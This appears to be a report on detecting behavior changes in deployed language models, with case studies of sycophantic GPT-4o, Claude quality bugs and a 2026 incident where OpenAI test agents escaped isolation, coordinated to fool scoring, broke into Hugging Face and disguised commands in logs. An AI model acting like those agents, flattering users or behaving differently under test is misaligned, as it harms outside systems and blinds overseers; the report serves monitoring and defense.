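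Even for the most expensive service, the answers for one audit cost only $0.14 with the Wikipedia prompts and $0.93 with longer conversational answers. At those prices, a daily Wikipedia audit would cost about $51 a year. Collecting 2,300 answers to look for a rise in refusals from 1% to 2% would cost between $1.30 and $11, depending on their length, plus the cost of scoring them. Cost is therefore a small obstacle for most companies. False alarms may be a bigger one, since a daily test at the 1% level would produce between three and four a year even if the model's behavior never changed.

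A significant result also shows only that the answers differ, so the team still has to read them to decide whether the change matters. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two services explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs of services had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy, often because both did badly in different ways.

### Tracking token probabilities

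Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. A team can track these logarithms instead of estimating the probabilities from many answers.

Suppose a team probes a model by asking whether a customer can return a worn coat and requiring the answer to begin with "Yes" or "No". An update then lowers the probability of "No" from 80% to 75%. From the answers alone, the team would need about 1,100 from before the update and 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It might need only a few requests if it could see the probabilities, and each request would have to produce only one token.

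The reported probabilities can still vary slightly between identical requests, for example because a provider processes them in different batches. The team therefore repeats each probe several times at the start and records the usual spread. A fall from 80% to 75% lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by about 0.065, which is more than six standard deviations if the logarithm's usual standard deviation is 0.01.

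This sensitivity is also a drawback, because new hardware or a different batch size could change the probabilities a little without any effect a customer would notice. Many providers don't return probabilities. And if a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of "No" depends on that reasoning, which may differ each time. Gao and colleagues' test needs only the text, so it works with any API.

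### One model name, two months apart

Probes can also detect changes in longer conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found such a change under a model name that OpenAI can point to new versions. They studied whether ChatGPT encourages users' delusions and conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted negative behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They weighted each by its strength.

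In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest through the API with 14 opening messages and compared the results with those that the benchmark Spiral-Bench had published in mid-August for the same messages and model name. When the same kind of model judge graded both sets, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

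The most likely explanation is an update to the GPT-5 model. Different people ran the two tests, so the procedure may have changed. But a change in the simulated user or the judge would probably also have affected chatgpt-4o-latest, the other model in both tests, which scored about the same in October as in August.

The size of the reversal is less certain. People who graded the October conversations found only about 2.6 times as much positive behavior as negative. The test also used just 14 conversations, and only the opening messages were fixed. After the first turn, the simulated user responded to what the model had written, so a small early change could grow over the next 19 turns. This is realistic, but it means a large difference in the final score may come from a smaller change in the model.

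According to OpenAI, the name refers to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so Kirgis and colleagues are not quite right that the version had stayed the same. A developer who had read OpenAI's description would have expected updates, but not necessarily a reversal in how the model treats vulnerable users.

The same study also found that probing a model through the API can give misleading results about the product people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, and it recommended outside help about 40 times as often in the interface. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction. A company that sells a chatbot should therefore send its probes through the interface its customers use.

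Averages over a conversation can also hide a change. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's recommendations peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. If an update moved a model from GPT-5's pattern to GPT-4o's, the average would stay about the same, but a user whose delusion was getting worse would receive less encouragement to seek help later in the conversation.

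### How small a change can probes detect?

A team that finds no change needs to know how large a change it could have missed. In the preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that most studies of changed behavior don't report this. He tests a set of probes much as a laboratory would test a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

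The experiment used two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. One group of 180 probes, made from 30 questions with six paraphrases each, measured self-interest, meaning whether a model accepts resources or access beyond what its task needs. A second group of 180 measured whether the model accepts human oversight, and a third had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the answers.

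**The null test** compares two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan ran it on 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest probes, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A 3-point change in a single comparison is therefore little reason to think that a model has changed.

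**Known doses** of harmful training data show whether the probes detect a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He also fine-tuned each model on correct answers to the same questions, to isolate the effect of the harmful content. This control mattered because even correct answers seemed to make the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 points, although he hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

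The smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level is about 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95% of them were the desired one. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The third group had only 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, so its smallest detectable change was larger, at 11 to 23 points.

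Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. Adding paraphrases helps less, because answers to different versions of the same question tend to agree. A better classifier would help little, since the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a harmful answer rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

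He argues that the judge's errors cancel out if the same judge scores both versions. This is true when nothing has changed, but the errors make a real difference look smaller. The judge in section 6 flagged 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, so when the share of bad answers rose by 4 points, the share it flagged rose by only 3.

A combined score can also hide a large change in one behavior. In a preliminary test with 47 questions on seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan compared the original Qwen model with one fine-tuned only on harmful advice. The overall share of desired answers fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, but the share on the self-interest questions fell by about 18 points. The largest of seven results overstates the true change on average, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions and ran the test again. The share then fell by 12 points, still clearly more than chance would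 explain.

### Changes that reasoning hides

Kaplan's most surprising result came from running the same fine-tuned models with reasoning on and off. The table shows how many percentage points the share of desired answers on self-interest fell, compared with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
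| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew. The 4.7-point fall at 25% was too small to distinguish from noise. A team that tested only with reasoning on would have approved the version trained on 75% harmful answers, and customers would have received much worse answers if somebody later turned reasoning off to save money.

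Measuring the model's internal activity directly also showed the change. When 75% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, one measure related to power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. This method requires access to the weights, which a provider's customers lack. It also can't show by itself that a change is harmful, because fine-tuning on correct advice moved the same measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did.

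In a separate run on the 75% version, even a short stretch of reasoning, up to 256 tokens, reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. Kaplan checked whether the model was reaching harmful conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them behind good answers, and found this in fewer than 2% of cases.

He offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, almost all answers were already good with reasoning on, which left little room for small differences to appear, though this can't explain most of a 30-point gap.

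The study tested only two small models, and larger ones might respond differently. Kaplan changed the models deliberately instead of observing a provider's updates, and he used only one training run for most doses. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which affects the reasoning-on column but not the other two.

A provider or customer can change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. A team should therefore record the reasoning setting with every probe and test the setting its customers use. If the team might ever reduce or disable reasoning, it should also test with reasoning off.

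### Tests that block an update

If the team controls when it switches to a new version, it can run the probes before the switch. Software engineers call this regression testing: they rerun tests that the old version passed to check that the new version hasn't broken anything. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for language models with three parts:

- A contract states what the application requires, such as that code must pass its tests or that output must follow a set format.
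- A test suite groups the probes by risk, so that an improvement in one group can't hide a failure in another.
- A gate compares each group's results with a threshold and blocks the update for review if any group falls short.

In their example of a coding assistant, the gate requires more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, 100% of structured outputs to have the right format, and no security violations.

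One test of the idea used several versions of Anthropic's Claude and ran each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for databases and logins worked consistently, but tasks that required structured output often failed when the version changed. For example, one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. An overall pass rate could have hidden these failures.

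They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent update. This is weak evidence, because they also saw identical prompts produce output that passed in one run and failed in another. They worked by hand through a web interface that doesn't show the exact model version, so they couldn't check whether it had changed.

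Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Small tests make such thresholds unreliable. Suppose a group has 10 prompts, the team runs each five times, and the gate requires at least 95% of the 50 runs to pass. If the runs are independent, a version with a true pass rate of 97% has a 19% chance of failing the gate, and a version with a true pass rate of 92% has a 23% chance of passing it. A larger test makes both errors less likely.

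Requiring zero violations doesn't guarantee a rate of zero either. If 50 runs contain no security violations, the true rate could still be almost 6%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a violation.

Tests can act as a gate for a new version only if the team can keep using the old one while it decides. A team that uses an alias may receive the new version before it has run any tests. In that case, running the same tests every day would shorten the time its customers are exposed to a problem, if the team has a fallback such as another provider's model or a person who can answer.

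### What probes miss

Probes can reveal a change only in situations that somebody thought to include. If all the shop's probes are in English, they won't show that an update has made its answers in Finnish worse. Single-message probes can't reveal behavior that appears only after 20 turns.

Drawing probes at random from real requests reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. If an update affects 1% of requests, a random set of 200 probes has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 18%. Even when the set includes an affected request, one changed answer among 200 is easy to mistake for ordinary randomness.

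Like the anchor items in section 6, probes about clothes go out of date when the shop starts to sell medicines, and new probes about doses have no earlier answers to compare with. The shop can keep sending the old probes and add the new ones, so that both have a baseline before the next update.

A more difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan had two model judges rate how much each of his probes looked like a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Probes that looked more like tests didn't show smaller changes than the others, which suggests that recognition didn't distort his results. But he didn't study a model that deliberately hides a change. All his probes were also artificial, so he couldn't compare them with real requests.

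He also cites evidence that this problem can be serious. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and become misaligned more generally. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it did well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model being tested seemed to recognize the evaluation.

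A team can make its probes harder to recognize by using real requests, where privacy rules allow, and sending them at irregular times among ordinary traffic. Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use, but his experiments don't test whether this works.

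## Would a drift dashboard have caught the language model failures on record?

Input drift scores would probably have missed most of the language model failures that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described since 2025. In most of these cases, users noticed the problem before the company understood it. Ordinary operational alerts did better in the most serious case, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but they didn't lead anyone to prevent it.

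The table compares six cases. The companies and outside investigators reported the causes and discoveries. The last three columns are inferences about what a dashboard would have shown, except for entries marked "documented".

| Case | What changed | What revealed it | Input drift | Output drift | Operational metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model | Use after release, including user feedback | Not at first | Yes, as after any update | No |
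| Faults in Claude, August 2025 | Software around the model | User reports | No | Only in narrow measures | Yes, if split by server type |
| Complaints about Codex, autumn 2025 | Small bugs, more frequent summarizing of conversations and more complex setups | User reports | Yes | Slight | Nothing in the main product metrics (documented) |
| Faults in Claude Code, spring 2026 | A setting, a bug and an instruction | User reports | Not at first | Probably | Yes, for the bug |
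| Goblins in ChatGPT, from November 2025 | The model | User complaints, then a word count | No | Yes (documented) | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | What agents did during a test | Security investigation | No | Yes, in records of actions | Yes (documented) |

These cases are a biased sample. Companies have little reason to publish an account of a fault that a dashboard caught within an hour, so public accounts overrepresent the failures that monitoring missed. Counts of public incidents have the same bias. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 incidents as silent, but one of its categories is silent by definition, and it treats Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, as an AI system.

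### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

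Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published principles for model behavior already discouraged it.

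User ratings were also a poor check on this update, because the same kind of rating had helped to train it. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on ratings produces more flattery, and the updated model then scores better on a test based on ratings. The A/B test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery could improve those too.

A monitor of users' messages would have had little to detect on the first day, because people were presumably asking much the same questions as the day before. A drift score for the answers would probably have risen. But any update to a model's personality changes its answers, so a successful update would have set off the same alarm.

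A direct test for sycophancy could have been small. Suppose graders would have found excessive flattery in 20% of the old version's answers and 40% of the new version's. About 80 answers from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. OpenAI's failure to check for sycophancy mattered more than any shortage of data. After withdrawing the new version, the company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

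### Three bugs in the software around Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to the infrastructure that runs the models:

- A routing bug sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones.
- A faulty setting on some servers occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, which could put Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.
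- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

The routing bug began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the bug much worse, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of users is higher because each person sends many requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

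Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August. Its own evaluations hadn't picked up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, lists the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the routing bug began.

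None of these bugs would have caused input drift directly, because they changed how the company processed requests and not what people asked. An overall quality score would also have moved very little. Suppose that 90% of answers were good on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones. The table shows how many graded answers an engineer would need from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

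| Comparison | Difference in good answers | Answers needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before and after August 5 (0.8% misrouted) | 0.08 points | About 2.2 million |
| All requests in a normal hour and the worst hour (16% misrouted) | 1.6 points | About 5,900 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 10 points | About 200 |

Splitting the data by server type would therefore have helped far more than collecting more of it. If someone had thought to count the short requests arriving at the servers for long ones, that count would have revealed this bug without a quality score.

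Engineers could also have used a simple measure to detect the corrupted answers, such as the share of answers to English questions that contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The compiler bug was harder to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is similar to sending a probe set to every type of server.

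### Later accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2025, people increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. Tibo (2025), a member of the Codex team, reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown an immediate sign of trouble. The team found no single large cause but several small ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, which had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

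Input monitoring could have helped here. Codex was summarizing the conversation and starting again from the summary in a growing share of sessions, and users were connecting more outside tools. A chart of session features would have shown both trends. An engineer would still have needed the evaluations, which confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose.

Anthropic had another series of quality problems in spring 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces them to three changes in its products:

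| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Bug in a feature that deleted old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive answers |
| New instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic's evaluations had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers much faster, and the company accepted that tradeoff. A dashboard would have shown response times improving. The company misjudged what users wanted, which no alert could have determined.

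The deletion bug did have a measurable operational effect. Claude Code normally reuses stored text from earlier in a session, which makes each request cheaper. By deleting reasoning at every turn, the bug prevented some of this reuse, and Anthropic believes this is why customers reached usage limits sooner than expected. An alert on the rate of reuse might have caught the bug within a day or so. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce.

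The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) describes the original set as too narrow to detect a drop of that size.

The best example of output monitoring that worked involved the least serious failure. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and staff investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

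OpenAI later split the count by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of all other answers. This led staff to a training reward that favored such metaphors. However, someone first had to choose which word to count. With ChatGPT's traffic, counting every word would have flagged "goblin" but probably also thousands of harmless changes in wording, since each new model writes a little differently.

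### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but it meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring, and seem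 to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI gives the dates of the main warnings in a technical report published that August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about network activity. Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
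| July 5 | An alert about an outage led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected that activity with the break-in |

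Input drift scores would not have helped, because OpenAI had chosen the tasks itself. Monitoring final answers might not have revealed anything strange either. But the agents' actions left large traces, including about 1.2 million message-board entries in an internal service they were supposed to use only for installing software.

The operational alerts at least partly worked. One came two weeks before the attack and another six days before. On-call staff let the suspicious network activity continue, perhaps because such activity can look like part of a test of hacking skills. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had observed one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

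This fits a wider pattern that Naveed and colleagues found in their review of monitoring. Tools largely automate observing a system and detecting problems, but investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

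Another OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia in June 2026, and the company noticed in August. Nothing led to a quick discovery, though the dates alone don't show whether any alert fired in between.

### Why averages miss rare, severe acts

Suppose that one request in a million leads an agent to do something seriously harmful. If a company reads 10,000 requests at random, the chance of finding at least one such act is:

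1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If such an act occurs about once in a million requests, having a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require reading about 3 million requests. Yet a service with 10 million requests a day would produce about ten of these acts daily.

An average is even less sensitive. If 1% of answers are bad in some ordinary way, adding one harmful act per million answers raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 1.0001%. A company would need about 155 billion graded answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that change.

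Giving severe acts more weight doesn't solve the problem. If one request in a million leads to a severe act that costs $1 million, the average cost is $1 per request, which is probably more than the company earns from it. But a random sample of 10,000 requests will show an average cost of zero 99% of the time and at least $100 the rest of the time, so the estimate will never be close to $1.

It helps to review the requests where harm is more likely. Suppose that 10 million requests include ten harmful acts, and that software flags one request in a thousand, such as those in which an agent contacts an unfamiliar outside system. If the flagged requests include 80% of the harmful acts, reading all 10,000 of them would uncover about eight. Reading 10,000 requests at random would uncover 0.01 on average. However, flagging works only for kinds of harm that somebody has anticipated.

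The arithmetic also assumes that each act is independent, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. After some set up a message board, hundreds of others joined within days. A behavior can therefore be absent from a company's records for months and then appear in hundreds of runs at once, so a low past rate is weak evidence of a low rate next week.

### What other operations practices can do

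Besides tracking drift scores, engineers who run software learn to limit access, set network alerts, keep logs and release changes in stages. These measures can work even when a harmful act doesn't change an average.

A limit on tool use can block an action the first time an agent tries it. If an assistant has no permission to issue refunds above €100, it doesn't matter how often it would try. But limits can fail. After the outage that began late on July 4, OpenAI restricted what agents could do with the internal service, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet.

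Several independent limits are safer than one. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. METR didn't test this claim, but considers it likely that OpenAI's classifiers for cybersecurity misuse, which OpenAI had turned off for the tests, would have blocked many of the actions.

Network alerts suit rare acts because a single event can trigger them, but they also need a rule for what happens next. A company could decide in advance that a test must stop whenever an agent contacts a system outside its permitted area, and that only somebody outside the testing team may restart it. This rule would cause some unnecessary interruptions, but on June 27 it might have taken the decision away from on-call staff who didn't have all the relevant information.

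Staged release protects users only if someone measures the right thing during the early stages. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group first, and the group liked it. Anthropic also releases changes to small canary groups, but three bugs still reached the public in 2025.

A small group may also send too few requests to reveal rare acts. If 1% of a service's 10 million daily requests go to a new version, a harmful act that occurs once in a million requests has only about a 50% chance of occurring even once in the first week. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. Both measures give people more time to notice common faults but help less with rare ones.

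Rollback was useful in several of these cases. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and Anthropic removed its instruction to write less after four days. Rolling back a model can't undo a break-in, so prevention matters more for agents that can act on other people's systems.

### Reading whole records of agent runs

The trace of an agent's run often includes its written reasoning as well as its actions. METR found that agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. A person who read that reasoning could tell that something was wrong without a statistical test.

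The records' length makes them difficult to read in full. METR reviewed about 1,300 records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per record. All of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR's small team was at OpenAI for six days in total, so it left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the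 first might have overstated the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although it powered only about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. Using an unrelated model for the analysis would reduce this risk.

The records weren't completely reliable either. In more than 7% of them, an agent had deliberately disguised which command it ran. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no case where an agent had successfully deleted records, though it couldn't rule this out. Companies should therefore keep logs where the agents they monitor can't change them.

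METR's findings are still strong evidence that reviewing records can reveal what happened, because many of the messages and quotations can be checked against each other. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but did not pay for the assessment. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

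Reviewing a random sample would have been more practical than reading everything. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 50,000, the 700 attackers made up 1.4% of them, and a random sample of 100 complete records would have included at least one attacker about 76% of the time. Attacks would have been extremely rare in a sample of everything that OpenAI's models did that week.

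This difference also determines how useful an automated reader is. Suppose that one flags 99% of harmful runs and mistakenly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | High-risk test | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful runs | 700 | 10 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 693 | About 10 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 493 | About 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 58% | 0.01% |

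In the test, more than half of the flags would lead an investigator to a real problem. In the ordinary service, the same reader's flags would include about ten real cases and 100,000 false alarms, so the company would need a much more accurate reader or a second check before anyone could investigate them.

Customers can review records too. Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analyzed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls during the problems of spring 2026. InfoQ reports that she found the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that it reasoned less. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults Anthropic found. Her analysis was a form of output drift monitoring, and it was informative because she measured the order of the agent's steps instead of a general distance between old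 and new answers.
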